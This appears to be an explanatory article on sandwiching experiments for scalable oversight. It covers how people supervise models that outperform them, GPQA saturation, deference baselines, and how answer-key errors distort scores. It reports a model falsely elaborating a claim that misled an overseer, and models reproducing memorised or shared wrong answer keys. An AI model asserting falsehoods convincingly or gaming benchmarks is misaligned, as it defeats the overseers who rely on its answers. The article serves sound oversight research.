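# Sandwiching datasets after AI models outperform the experts who validated them

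## What a sandwiching experiment needs from its question set

A sandwiching experiment tests whether people can supervise an AI model that knows more than they do. Researchers choose a task on which the model does better than ordinary participants but worse than specialists. The name comes from the model's place between the two groups. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without the specialists' help, and the specialists then mark the result. The 2022 study that first tried the design used multiple-choice questions, so its scores depend on the answer key.

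The wider problem, supervising an AI system reliably on tasks where it outperforms its supervisors, is called scalable oversight. People now supervise language models largely by rating their answers, and training pushes the model toward answers that people rate highly. This works only while the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) gives two definitions of the term. In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues used it to mean making effective use of limited human oversight in training. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, used it to mean supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires, and sandwiching belongs to this later sense. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented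 case in which a frontier laboratory uses protocols for this kind of supervision in production. But AI systems already oversee other AI systems inside those laboratories, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors that lists ways of verifying this oversight among its critical priorities.

### Cotra's proposal

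Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed sandwiching in 2021. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell had anticipated the idea in 2019, according to *Confirmation bias* (2025). Cotra's running example was medical advice from GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time. GPT-3 had been trained on a vast amount of text about illness, but by default it continued a question about symptoms the way a random internet user might. It could probably have given better advice than it did. The problem was how people who knew less medicine than GPT-3 could get that advice from it, and how they would know when they had the best advice it could give.

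Ajeya Cotra suggested practising on cases where somebody can still check a model's work. First, experts train a model with their own demonstrations and feedback, which sets a standard. Then people without the expertise try to train a model to the same standard. For example, non-programmers might train a coding model, or people who barely know French might train a translator. They may break the problem into pieces, or use models to explain technical terms and fetch papers. They may not draw on the experts' knowledge, because the aim is to find a process that would work without experts.

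Cotra also wanted fuzzy tasks, meaning tasks with no simple automatic measure of success. Go is not fuzzy, because a rule that records who won was enough to train DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero to play better than any human, so nobody had to judge moves they could not understand. Advice, research summaries and stories have no such rule. Somebody has to judge them, and the difficulty of supervising a more capable system lies in that judgement.

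### What Bowman and colleagues kept and what they relaxed

Bowman and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, turned the proposal into a protocol with three parties. The non-expert participants, or overseers, understand the task and want to do it well but lack some crucial knowledge or skill. The model has most or all of that knowledge but does not reliably apply it. The experts have everything they need to judge the outcome, and their judgement serves as an upper bound on the quality of supervision.

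A sandwiching experiment runs in two loops. In the inner loop, the overseers repeatedly try to get the model to perform well until they are convinced it does. The experts then compare the result with that of a model they have carefully supervised themselves. The outer loop repeats this process with revised oversight methods and ends with a judgment on whether any method of that type is good enough for the task, and how badly it fails where it does fail. The experts come in only at the end of each inner loop because the overseers represent people who will one day have nobody to ask. If an expert corrected them along the way, the experiment would no longer test whether they can tell for themselves that the model is right. The researchers want a method that overseers can apply correctly on the first attempt, without outside evaluation.

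Bowman and colleagues relaxed the protocol in two ways for their own experiment. In one, which they call the static model, overseers may talk to the model but not retrain it. This rules out many strategies, but success through conversation alone is nearly as good evidence as success under the full protocol.

The other relaxation replaces experts with labels. If the task is a multiple-choice test with an answer key, the researchers can compare the overseers' choices with the key without bringing in experts. This is cheap and repeatable, but Cotra had asked for tasks with no automatic measure of success, and a key is an automatic measure. The difficulty remains only because the researchers have the key and the overseers do not. An expert who meets a surprising answer can also read the reasoning behind it, look something up and change her mind. A key can only match or fail to match, so whatever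 experts contribute must already be in it. Bowman and colleagues add that without experts they could not measure the best performance that expert supervision would have gotten from the model.

In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) restated the three roles but gave both human roles to language models in most of their tests. One model played a non-expert who wants a website. Another took the expert's place and checked the resulting requirements document against items from a target document, which a language model had drafted from a real site. With GPT-5 as the writer, the share of items satisfied over 37 test cases was 0.50 after ordinary conversation and 0.67 under their method of structured questions. They validated the simulated user against real ones and had people score some finished websites, so the result does not depend on simulation alone.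 But in the main comparison, the standard of correctness was a stored document, and no expert judged the requirements documents.

### The 2022 experiment

Bowman and colleagues used two question sets, MMLU, where the overseers lacked knowledge, and QuALITY, where they lacked time. MMLU has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students gathered them from free online sources such as practice exams (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*). QuALITY (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) consists of questions about stories and articles of around 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Each text takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, and the overseers had five.

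The model was a 52-billion-parameter assistant. Surge AI, a data-labelling firm, supplied five participants per task. Each answered 100 questions with the model's help, then a different 100 without it or any other resource. In the assisted condition they could chat freely, reset the conversation when they suspected the model was sticking to an earlier mistake, and give an answer with a level of confidence. Several learned to ask the model whether each answer choice was true or false, one at a time, and on QuALITY to ask for a quotation they could search for. The table gives accuracy in per cent from Bowman and colleagues; the vote combines four participants' answers, weighted by confidence.

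| | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided overseer, average | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Unaided overseers, vote | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Model, direct answer | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model, best of 20 reasoning samples | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Assisted overseer, average | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Assisted overseers, vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Expert, published estimates | 90.0 | 93.5 |

Overseers working with the model did better than either did alone. Taken individually, they scored about ten points above the model's best score. This is unusual. A meta-analysis of 106 studies, cited in *READY or Not* (2026), found that people and AI together do worse on average than the better of the two alone, and *Confirmation bias* says the benefit depends heavily on the task.

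The overseers were overconfident. When the vote reached its maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY. In one case the model falsely told a participant, with some elaboration, that a 1939 experiment on leadership had found democratic groups the most productive. The participant accepted this, and only the answer key exposed the mistake. The interface also showed overseers the correct answer after every question, which the full protocol forbids. That let them learn which tactics worked, although accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average from the first half of the assisted questions to the second.

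Bowman and colleagues left two people out of the results in the table, one from each task's five participants. Without any help, these two scored far above the rest, 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY. Both had beaten the model's best score, so the model had no clear advantage over them and the experiment was no longer a sandwich in their case. Removing them follows from the design but, as the researchers acknowledge, makes it harder to observe cases where the model does not help. With them included, the unaided averages would have been about 63% on MMLU and 57% on QuALITY. Whether someone counts as a non-expert depends on both the person and the question set, and here the researchers could only determine it from the scores.

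The bottom row of the table also needs care. The 90% for MMLU is an estimate, and no experts took the test to produce it. Hendrycks and colleagues used the accuracy of test-takers at the 95th percentile on the corresponding exams, around 87% for the US medical licensing exams, made an educated guess where they had no figure, and arrived at 89.8%. Bowman and colleagues describe the figure as the hypothesised performance of a committee of experts. Pang and colleagues measured the 93.5% for QuALITY by having three new annotators read each of 20 passages without a time limit and scoring their majority vote on 367 questions. These "experts" were crowdworkers who had read the text, and the answer key was itself a majority vote of earlier readers and the question's writer.

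### Gap recovered

To compare oversight methods across question sets it helps to have one number. Gap recovered is the share of the distance between unaided overseer and expert that a method closes:

gap recovered = (T − U) / (E − U)

Here T, U and E are the scores of the assisted overseer, the unaided overseer and the expert. The result is 0 if the method adds nothing and 1 if it brings overseers up to expert level. For MMLU, with the assisted vote as T and the average unaided individual as U, it is (78.0 − 57.2) / (90.0 − 57.2) = 0.63.

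That figure compares a vote among four people with one person working alone, which makes the method look better. If both conditions use a vote, it falls to (78.0 − 66.0) / (90.0 − 66.0) = 0.50. The same comparison on QuALITY gives (86.0 − 50.0) / (93.5 − 50.0) = 0.83. Each vote also covers only 100 questions, and the questions differ between conditions, so the 12-point gain on MMLU has a standard error of about 6 points.

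The formula is also sensitive to both ends of its scale. For the same overseer performance, the 0.63 becomes 0.75 if experts would score 85% on MMLU, and 0.55 if they would score 95%. The lower end depends on who is recruited. Bowman and colleagues knew of no other human scores on MMLU, but Hendrycks and colleagues had reported that unspecialised workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk got 34.5%. If U were that score and everything else stayed the same, the overseers would have recovered 0.78 of the gap.

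### The conditions

M is the model's score on its own. It is also the deference baseline, the score an overseer gets by accepting every answer the model gives. The design requires U < M < E. If M is below U, the overseers are not supervising anything more capable than themselves, and if M is above E, the experts can no longer serve as the upper bound. QuALITY met this condition comfortably in 2022, with U = 50.0, M = 66.9 and E = 93.5. MMLU met it for individuals, but the overseers' unaided vote scored 66.0 and the model's best score was 65.6, so as a group the overseers were already level with the model.

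Besides this order, the experiment needs a model that falls short of the experts, on a good share of the questions, because it fails to use knowledge it has. If it lacks the knowledge, no method of questioning will extract it, and a low gap recovered reflects what the model lacks rather than how well the method works. Bowman and colleagues treat the overseers' gain over the model as prima facie evidence that the model had knowledge it did not use. Some of the model's mistakes must also be ones a careful person can catch, or T will never rise above M.

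E should come from people who answered the questions under documented conditions. QuALITY has such a figure, but MMLU does not. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports separate figures for experts and skilled non-experts on GPQA, a later set of graduate-level science questions.

The answer key has to be right much more often than the overseers are. Someone who answered every question correctly would still lose a point for each percentage point of wrong answers in the key, and the remaining gap between the assisted vote and the expert estimate on MMLU was only 12 points. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) re-checked MMLU questions by hand and found a non-negligible share of errors.

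Neither the overseers nor the model should have had the answers beforehand. Questions from free online sources are a risk because language models train on web text. Bowman and colleagues concede that multiple-choice questions are common online and that their model had, to some extent, trained for this task. If a model remembers an answer, M rises even though the model hasn't used the skill that the overseers are trying to direct.

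Researchers usually measure E and settle the answer key once, when they build the question set. M changes with every new model, and the scoring works the same way whether M is below or above E.

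## Testing whether the model still sits between the overseer and the experts

A question set that met the condition U < M < E with one model needs to be tested again with the next. Published scores are a poor substitute because the people who earned them often answered different questions, with different amounts of time and different tools, and most scores combine all subjects.

### The procedure

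The test has six steps.

1. Divide the questions by subject. Settle how long people get for each question and which tools they may use.
2. Have the model answer every question alone, with whatever prompting gets the best score out of it. This is M, the deference baseline.
3. Have overseers answer without the model but with everything else the assisted group will have, such as web search. This is U.
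4. Have experts answer the questions in their own subject without seeing the key. They should be people who took no part in writing, checking or selecting the questions. This is E.
5. Check that U < M < E in each subject, and set aside the subjects where it fails.
6. Have other overseers answer the same questions with the model's help. This is T. Compare it with M as well as with U.

Step 2 comes early because it takes little work. If the model's score is far above every published expert score, there is little point in recruiting people for the remaining steps.

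The model's score depends on how researchers prompt it. In the 2022 experiment, the best of 20 reasoning samples scored eight points above the direct answer on MMLU. In OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1-preview scored 73.3% on a set of science questions with one attempt at each, and 78.3% with a majority vote over 64 attempts. If researchers use the lower figure as M, assisted overseers can seem to contribute judgement when they contributed only a second attempt.

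The model may also answer differently in conversation. *Confirmation bias* compared people's final answers with answers the researchers had collected from the model beforehand. In 72 cases, the person ended up right although the model's earlier answer was wrong. In 20 of those, the model had supported the right answer during the conversation, so the person only had to agree.

Tools matter just as much for U. *Confirmation bias* contains two studies, both with two-option questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. In Study 1, people answering from their own knowledge got 55% right. In Study 2, ten people who had no AI but could search the web, with about 20 minutes per question, got 73% right. The model's answers in that study were 75% right, so U with web access was close to M. The people and the questions differed between the studies, so web search does not account for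 the whole 18-point difference. Two of the ten web searchers scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants who saw the model's answers.

### GPQA from 2023 to 2026

GPQA (graduate-level, Google-proof questions and answers) is the clearest case of a question set that once met the conditions and no longer does. David Rein and colleagues published it in 2023, with 448 four-option questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry and meant to keep U low even when people can look things up. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, skilled non-experts scored 34% with unrestricted web access, spending more than 30 minutes per question on average. Experts who held or were pursuing a PhD in the field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes they acknowledged in retrospect. GPT-4 scored 39%.

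In 2023, GPT-4 scored between the non-experts and the experts on GPQA, but it was only five points above the non-experts, and blind guessing gives 25%. GPT-4o fit the sandwiching setup better in 2024, scoring about 50% on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset that most researchers now use.

In September 2024 OpenAI announced that its model o1 was the first to outperform experts with PhDs on Diamond. The company had recruited the experts for the comparison, and it added that the result does not make o1 more capable than a PhD in all respects. o1 scored 77.3% with one attempt per question. The experts scored just under 70%, according to the news report excerpted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*; OpenAI's post does not give their score.

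o1 scored 92.8% in physics, 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry. OpenAI doesn't say how many questions each subject has, but the overall and subject scores for o1 and GPT-4o are consistent only if there are about 86 in physics, 93 in chemistry and 19 in biology. There are no expert scores by subject either. If the experts scored close to 70% in each, o1 was far ahead of them in physics, about level in biology and behind in chemistry. In that case, the chemistry questions, nearly half of Diamond, could still have served for a sandwiching experiment with o1, though the overall score doesn't show this. The biology result is inconclusive because each of the roughly 19 questions is worth about five percentage points.

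The best models now score so high on GPQA Diamond that differences between subjects hardly matter. In September 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard with 95.45%. Vals AI, a company that tests models, no longer runs the questions on new models because scores have saturated. GPT-6 Astra leads Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* with 96.3%, and it would still score 92% in chemistry if all its mistakes were in that subject.

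Developers sometimes report better scores than anyone else can reproduce, but on Diamond the differences are small. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared published scores with its own runs for eight models released between 2023 and 2025. The largest difference was 2.8 points, and none was statistically significant. For GPT-5, OpenAI reported 85.7% and Epoch AI measured 84.5%. Six of the seven developer-reported scores were higher than Epoch AI's, by about 1.5 points on average, which is small compared with the uncertainty about the experts.

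### Why the expert figures disagree

Experts have scored 65%, 74% and just under 70% on GPQA. The first two scores come from the validators, the specialists who tested the full set when Rein and colleagues built it. The third comes from experts OpenAI recruited to answer the Diamond subset. OpenAI's post doesn't say how many it recruited, how long they had, what they could look up or whether each of them answered only questions in their own specialism. Any of these could move the score by several points.

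Artificial Analysis reports 65% and 34% as the expert and non-expert scores on Diamond, but *Sanity Checks* gives them for all 448 questions. They can't be right for Diamond. Vals AI says a question was included in Diamond if the expert validators answered it correctly and at most one of three non-experts did. Under that rule, the experts' average is 100% and the non-experts' average is at most 33.3%.

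That 100% is useless as a value for E. An expert may get a question right by luck or because it falls in the part of the field they know best, and the rule keeps those questions along with the ones any specialist could answer. For a fair figure, researchers need experts who played no part in the selection. Let p be the chance that a randomly chosen expert gets a given question right. Among questions that two experts have already answered correctly, a third expert's expected score is the average of p³ divided by the average of p², both taken over the original set.

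If an expert has a 65% chance of answering each question correctly, the third expert should still score about 65% on the questions both validators got right. If the chance is 90% for half the questions and 40% for the other half, the average is still 65%, but the third expert should score about 82% on the selected questions, because selection removes most of the hard or faulty ones. OpenAI's recruits scored near the lower figure. Much of the validators' success may have been luck. The recruits may also have been less specialised, or Diamond may be harder than the calculation assumes, since it also leaves out questions that non-experts could answer.

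The rule biases non-experts' scores in the opposite direction. It keeps questions on which they did badly, partly through bad luck, so a new group of equally able people should do better on Diamond than the original group did. An experiment that takes U from the original validators and measures T with new people will therefore find some improvement even if the oversight method has no effect.

The model had no part in the selection, so luck hasn't inflated its score. But requiring two experts to agree with the key removes many questions with wrong or ambiguous answers, which raises the score of any competent model. Comparing a model's result on Diamond with the experts' 65% on the full set therefore favours the model.

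In September 2024, the choice of expert standard and the uncertainty in the scores affected whether o1 appeared to outperform experts. It scored about eight points higher than OpenAI's recruits. That lead was not beyond doubt, because the difference has a standard error of more than four points if we treat the two scores as separate samples of 198 answers. Vals AI measured o1 at only 73.2%, below the 82% expert standard. For a model that scores 96%, the choice of standard no longer matters.

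### The deference baseline

Suppose a model scores 75%, and people score 71% with its help but would have scored 55% alone. The researchers can truthfully report that the model's help raised scores by 16 points, but the people would have scored four points higher by copying the model's answers without reading the questions. Step 6 therefore compares T with M.

Overseers move away from M in two ways. They correct some of the model's wrong answers, and they overturn some of its right ones. Let c be the share of wrong answers they correct and w the share of right answers they replace with a wrong one. Then

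T = M(1 − w) + (1 − M)c

and T is greater than M only if c/w is greater than M/(1 − M). With a model that is right half the time, the overseers merely have to be more likely to correct a wrong answer than to spoil a right one. With a model at 75% they have to be three times as likely, and with a model at 96%, 24 times. People who are exactly as good at telling right answers from wrong ones as they were two years ago can fall below the baseline just because the model has improved.

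Gap recovered doesn't measure whether the model still sits between the overseer and the experts. Bowman and colleagues put unaided overseers at 57.2% on MMLU and experts at an estimated 90%. On those figures, an overseer who copies every answer from a model that scores 95% recovers (95 − 57.2) / (90 − 57.2) = 115% of the gap, while one who works hard and scores 90% recovers only 100%. The problem began before models reached the expert estimate. OpenAI reports 88% on MMLU for GPT-4o, so copying its answers recovers about 94% of the gap, far more than the 63% that the assisted vote recovered in 2022 with a weaker model.

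Beating the baseline doesn't prove that the overseers supervised the model, either. *Confirmation bias* reanalyzed the data from the 2022 experiment to find out why the overseers had beaten the model. On MMLU, participants were less likely to be right when their conversation with the model ran to more than one turn. People may talk longer about harder questions, but the result also fits a strategy in which participants answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's.

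On four-option questions, someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest scores about 57.2% unaided. If they instead copy the model's direct answer whenever they don't know, and the model is right on 57.2% of those questions too, they would score roughly 75.6%. The assisted overseers in 2022 averaged 75.4%. The close match is partly coincidence. People and models tend to struggle with the same questions, which would lower the predicted score, and the participants talked with the model for about 11 turns per question. Still, copying the model's answers this way gains about 18 points over both the person and the model alone, without anyone having to evaluate an argument.

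It also stops working as models improve. With a model that is 96% accurate, the same person gains at most 1.7 points over copying all of its answers, because the model already correctly answers nearly every question they can.

Some debate experiments have two copies of a model argue for opposite answers before a human judge. In their comparison condition, a single adviser argues for an answer the researchers have assigned, which is correct half the time, so copying the adviser scores 50% however strong the model is. *Confirmation bias* argues that this leaves out the situation people will face, in which they know which answer the model would give and that it is usually right. Its authors knew of no published test in which a human judge using an oversight protocol beat one who simply heard a modern frontier model argue for the answer it had chosen.

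### Assisted people when the AI is ahead

Researchers outside AI safety have studied many times how people perform when the AI is better than they are. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the meta-analysis of human-AI teams mentioned earlier, covers experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together.

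Effects are in Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of the standard deviation. People with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when the person alone was better than the AI (g = 0.46) but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

One experiment in their collection tested different tasks with the same interface and the same kind of participants. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI got 73% right, people alone 55% and people with the AI 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI also got 73%, but people alone got 81% and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at deciding when to trust it. If that is right, people supervise an AI best on tasks they already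 do better than it does, where they need its help least.

These results did not differ significantly by type of participant, which ranged from crowdworkers to doctors, or by whether participants saw the AI's explanations or confidence. In more than 95% of the combinations, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as in a sandwiching experiment.

There are reasons not to apply −0.54 directly to today's question sets. The experiments varied enormously, and Vaccaro and colleagues could explain only part of the variation. Most of the AI systems predate chat models that a person can question. *Confirmation bias* notes that the overall loss disappears when only the 2022 and 2023 studies are kept. Losses were also specific to tasks where people chose from fixed options (g = −0.27), as they do in multiple-choice sandwiching. In open-ended tasks where people produced something,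 the average effect was slightly positive, though not significantly different from zero.

The two studies in *Confirmation bias* are closer to this case, because the participants dealt with language models and the researchers were studying oversight. In Study 1, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions, talked to a GPT-3.5 model about each for as long as they wanted (about seven minutes on average) and answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answers were right on exactly three of the four. The participants knew the model was usually but not always right, and they had instructions on the tactics that had seemed to work in 2022. Their final answers were 71% correct, significantly below the model's 75%.

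The published counts are enough to work out c and w. Each person saw one question that the model got wrong, which gives 192 such cases. People ended up right in 72 of them, so c is 37.5%. Overall accuracy was 71%, which means people got about 82% of the other 576 questions right, so w is about 18%. People therefore corrected the model's wrong answers at about twice the rate they abandoned its right ones, but they needed to do so at three times the rate to match the model's accuracy.

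Even the 37.5% overstates how well supervision worked. It includes 20 cases in which the model changed its answer unprompted or because of how the person phrased the question. In another four, the person seems to have given the opposite of the answer they intended. Six more people got nothing useful out of the conversation, one broke the rules by consulting an outside source, and one already knew the answer. That leaves 40 of 192 cases, or 21%, in which the person caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from what it said.

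Half the participants in Study 1 first read the model's arguments for both answers. They did better than the other half on the questions the model had got wrong, and their overall accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the others. This looks like progress, but the researchers had not planned the comparison on those questions, and 73% is no better than copying the model's answers.

Study 2 made it harder to blame poor results on unskilled, rushed or unmotivated participants. It recruited 106 freelancers who had done well on a trial task and paid them $17.50 per question for 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then searched the web for about 20 minutes. Half of them also got a list of questions that GPT-4 suggested looking into. The group with the list scored 73%, the group without it 74%, and the model 75%. Thirty-nine participants in a later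 wave could earn an extra $15 for every correct answer, and they did about as well as everyone else.

Research made people more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. They seem to have taken each claim they could confirm as support for the conclusion. A wrong answer from a capable model contains many true statements, so most of what a person checks will turn out to be true.

In both studies, M performed well below the experts who verified the questions, so it still sat between the overseers and the experts. Neither study tested a model that also outperforms the experts. But people scored lower than they would have by copying a model that was wrong on a quarter of questions. There is no obvious reason why they should do better against one that is wrong on 4%, where there are fewer errors to correct and wrongly changing a correct answer lowers accuracy just as much.

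### How many questions can still show an effect

Overseers can improve on the model only on questions it gets wrong. The table gives the number of such questions left in Diamond for several models. The last column, M/(1 − M), is how many times as likely overseers must be to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, just to match the model's score. Scores are from Vals AI, except the one for GPT-6 Astra, which is from Artificial Analysis. Some question counts are fractions because the scores average more than one pass through the questions.

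| Model | Score on Diamond, % | Wrong answers out of 198 | Ratio needed to beat copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 50.3 | 98.5 | 1.0 |
| o1 | 73.2 | 53.0 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 28.5 | 5.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 91.7 | 16.5 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (February 2026) | 95.5 | 9.0 | 21 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.3 | 7.3 | 26 |

At 96% accuracy, the model gets about 190 questions right and 8 wrong. An overseer who corrects all eight errors and leaves everything else alone gains four points. One who wrongly overrides a tenth of the 190 correct answers loses 19 questions, or almost ten points. At the rates from Study 1, correcting 37.5% of the model's errors and overriding 18% of its correct answers, the result would be about 80%, which is 16 points worse than copying the model's answers. People who knew the model was right 96% of the time would presumably override it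 less, but they would also catch fewer of its mistakes. Some of the eight may not be mistakes, because the answer key can be wrong.

Eight questions are also too few for a reliable statistical test. Suppose a group of overseers goes through Diamond once, and the researchers count only the questions that either the group or the model gets right, but not both. If the group is no better than the model, each of these questions is equally likely to favor either one. For its improvement to be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test, the group must correct at least six of the model's eight errors without changing any right answers to wrong ones. If it gets one of the model's 190 right answers wrong, it must correct all eight errors. If it gets two wrong, even correcting all eight is not enough.

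Recruiting more overseers helps only a little. It would show more precisely how people handle these eight questions, but eight are too few to show much about how people would handle the model's mistakes on other questions. The researchers need more questions that the model gets wrong. Suppose overseers catch half of a model's errors and spoil only one right answer in a hundred, which is much better than anyone managed in the studies above. If the model scores 75%, about 75 questions are enough for an 80% chance of a significant result. If it scores 96%, the same overseers still beat copying the model's answers by one percentage point, but showing this takes roughly 2,100 questions.

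## What a key made by experts is worth once the model beats them

Every score in the previous section measures agreement with an answer key, which may contain errors. Those errors mattered little while models were weak, because a model that missed half the questions was mostly making its own mistakes. When a model misses only eight of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions, errors in the key may account for several of the misses.

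### What an expert's score measures

Three quantities are easy to confuse. An expert's score is the share of questions on which a specialist, working without the key, picks the stored answer. The key's accuracy is the share of stored answers that are true, or 1 − e, where e is the key error rate. The model's true accuracy, a, is the share of questions to which it gives the true answer. Instead of a, researchers observe A, the share of questions on which the model agrees with the key, and they usually call that accuracy. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) points out that many benchmarks have confounded true accuracy and agreement with the key.

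A developer who reports that a model outperforms experts is comparing A, the model's score against the key, with the experts' scores. GPQA's validators scored 65%, but a model that scores 96% is not necessarily more reliable than the key. The 65% doesn't estimate how often the key is right, because the key was produced differently.

A chemist writing a question can start from a result she has worked with for years and build the question backwards from it. If a reviewer objects that a second option is defensible at high temperature, she specifies the temperature. If another finds the wording unclear, she rewrites it. A validator then sees the finished question for the first time, perhaps a little outside his own specialism. He may well get it wrong and, after reading her explanation, agree that he did. GPQA's validators acknowledged enough such mistakes that their score is 74% when those mistakes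 are discounted.

A rough calculation shows how much more accurate a key can be than the people who checked it. Suppose writers have the right answer to 90% of their own questions, while validators find the true answer 70% of the time and spread their mistakes evenly over the three wrong options. A validator will then match the key on 64% of questions. Part of Diamond's selection rule is to keep only the questions on which two validators both matched the key. Of the original questions, 44.1% survive with a right key and 0.1% with a wrong one, so the remaining key is 99.8% accurate even though the validators scored 64%. A model that scores 96% on the remaining questions is far ahead of the validators but still almost four points below the key's accuracy.

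This depends heavily on the validators making different mistakes from the writer. If the wrong keys come from a misconception that is common in the field, each validator might share it 60% of the time, and 7.5% of the surviving keys would then be wrong. This would be hard to detect from the validators' scores, because they would match the key on 69% of the original questions instead of 64%.

The model is more accurate than the key only if it is right more often on the questions where they differ, since on the rest they are right or wrong together. A model that scores 96% on Diamond differs from the key on eight questions. The score doesn't show which is more accurate, because all eight count against the model whichever answer is true.

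### From agreement to true accuracy

To get from A to a, assume first that the model is no more likely to be wrong on a question with a wrong key than on any other. The model and the key can then agree in two ways. Both may have the true answer, which happens on a(1 − e) of the questions. Or both may be wrong, which happens on (1 − a)e of them, and have the same wrong option, which happens with some probability c. (This c is unrelated to the correction rate in the previous section.) Together:

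A = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e c

Solving for a gives

a = (A − e c) / (1 − e − e c)

If 5% of a key's answers are wrong and each question has four options, a model and a key that are both wrong will give the same answer a third of the time by chance. A measured accuracy of 90% then implies a true accuracy of (0.90 − 0.0167) / (0.95 − 0.0167) = 94.6%. Almost five of the ten points the model seems to lose come from questions it answered correctly. The same correction raises a specialist's score less, from 65% to about 68%.

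With a measured 96%, the formula gives 101%, which is impossible. Under these assumptions, the highest possible score is 95%, which is what a flawless model would get. So either the key has fewer wrong answers than assumed, at most 4%, or the model tends to repeat the key's mistakes.

The value of c has almost no influence here. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on MMLU and found that when two models both missed a question, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, against a third by chance. With c = 0.6, the measured 90% still implies 94.6%. The result depends far more on the assumption that the model and the key go wrong on unrelated questions, which there is little reason to believe. Question writers are most likely to make mistakes on confusing or ambiguous questions, and models probably are too.

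Researchers can still put limits on a without that assumption. Agreement with the key and agreement with the truth can differ only on questions with a wrong key, so a lies within e of A. If A is 90% and e is 5%, a is between 85% and 95%. The 94.6% estimate is near the top of this range because independence implies that the model answers nearly all of the wrongly keyed questions correctly.

Xu and colleagues proved that A is a lower bound on a if, where the key is wrong, the model chooses the true answer more often than any single wrong one. They also proved that if annotators tend to be right on the same questions, their average accuracy is at most the square root of the average rate at which they agree with each other. This bound becomes exact as the number of annotators grows. Annotators who agree on 60% of questions can therefore be right on at most about 77%. A model whose agreement with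 the pooled labels exceeds this limit is better than the average annotator. Several models for sentiment analysis and for judging whether one sentence follows from another already passed this test in 2021. But passing it doesn't show that a model is better than the pooled labels, which serve as the key here.

### When the model repeats the key's mistakes

Now suppose that 8% of the keys are wrong and the model still scores 96%. It can match at most all of the right keys, which gives 92%. The remaining four points have to come from the 8% of questions with wrong keys, so the model must have matched at least half of those. On Diamond, that would be 16 wrong keys, with the model giving the same false answer on at least eight of them. In general, the share of wrong keys that the model matches is at least

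1 − (1 − A)/e

A model with a true accuracy of 96% would match only about 1% of the key's wrong answers if its mistakes were independent of the key's.

The model's true accuracy is then between 88% and 96%, so the score cannot be an underestimate. If more than 8% of the keys were wrong, a measured 96% would have to overstate the model's accuracy. Any model's score is an overestimate once the key error rate is more than twice the share of questions on which the model and the key differ, because the condition in Xu and colleagues' proof can no longer hold.

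A model can come to match wrong keys by memorising them. If the questions and answers are online, the model can learn the stored answers in training, including the errors. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) ran 114 models on seven benchmarks and flagged questions on which stronger models agreed with the key less often than weaker ones. One reward model, which scores answers by how much people would prefer them, agreed with the flagged keys 78% of the time. Similar models agreed 38% of the time, although most of these questions had only two options. The developer had trained the model on 40 million pairs of answers from public preference data. The model may have seen the labels, or the developer may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark, but Land and Bikel could not tell which without the training data. The anomaly appeared only on questions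 about which answer people prefer. On factual multiple-choice questions, reward models matched flagged keys no more often than other models did.

The 38% probably underestimates how often models match wrong keys in general. The flagged questions are those on which strong models tend to reject the stored answer, so they would not include questions where most strong models give the same wrong answer as the key.

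Shared misconceptions can have the same effect without any leak. A wrong key is often a mistake that a well-trained person would make, and models learn from textbooks and forum posts that contain the same mistake. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found that larger image classifiers reproduced systematic labelling errors more than smaller ones did. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Kim and colleagues found that two models' errors coincide more when both are accurate, even if different companies built them.

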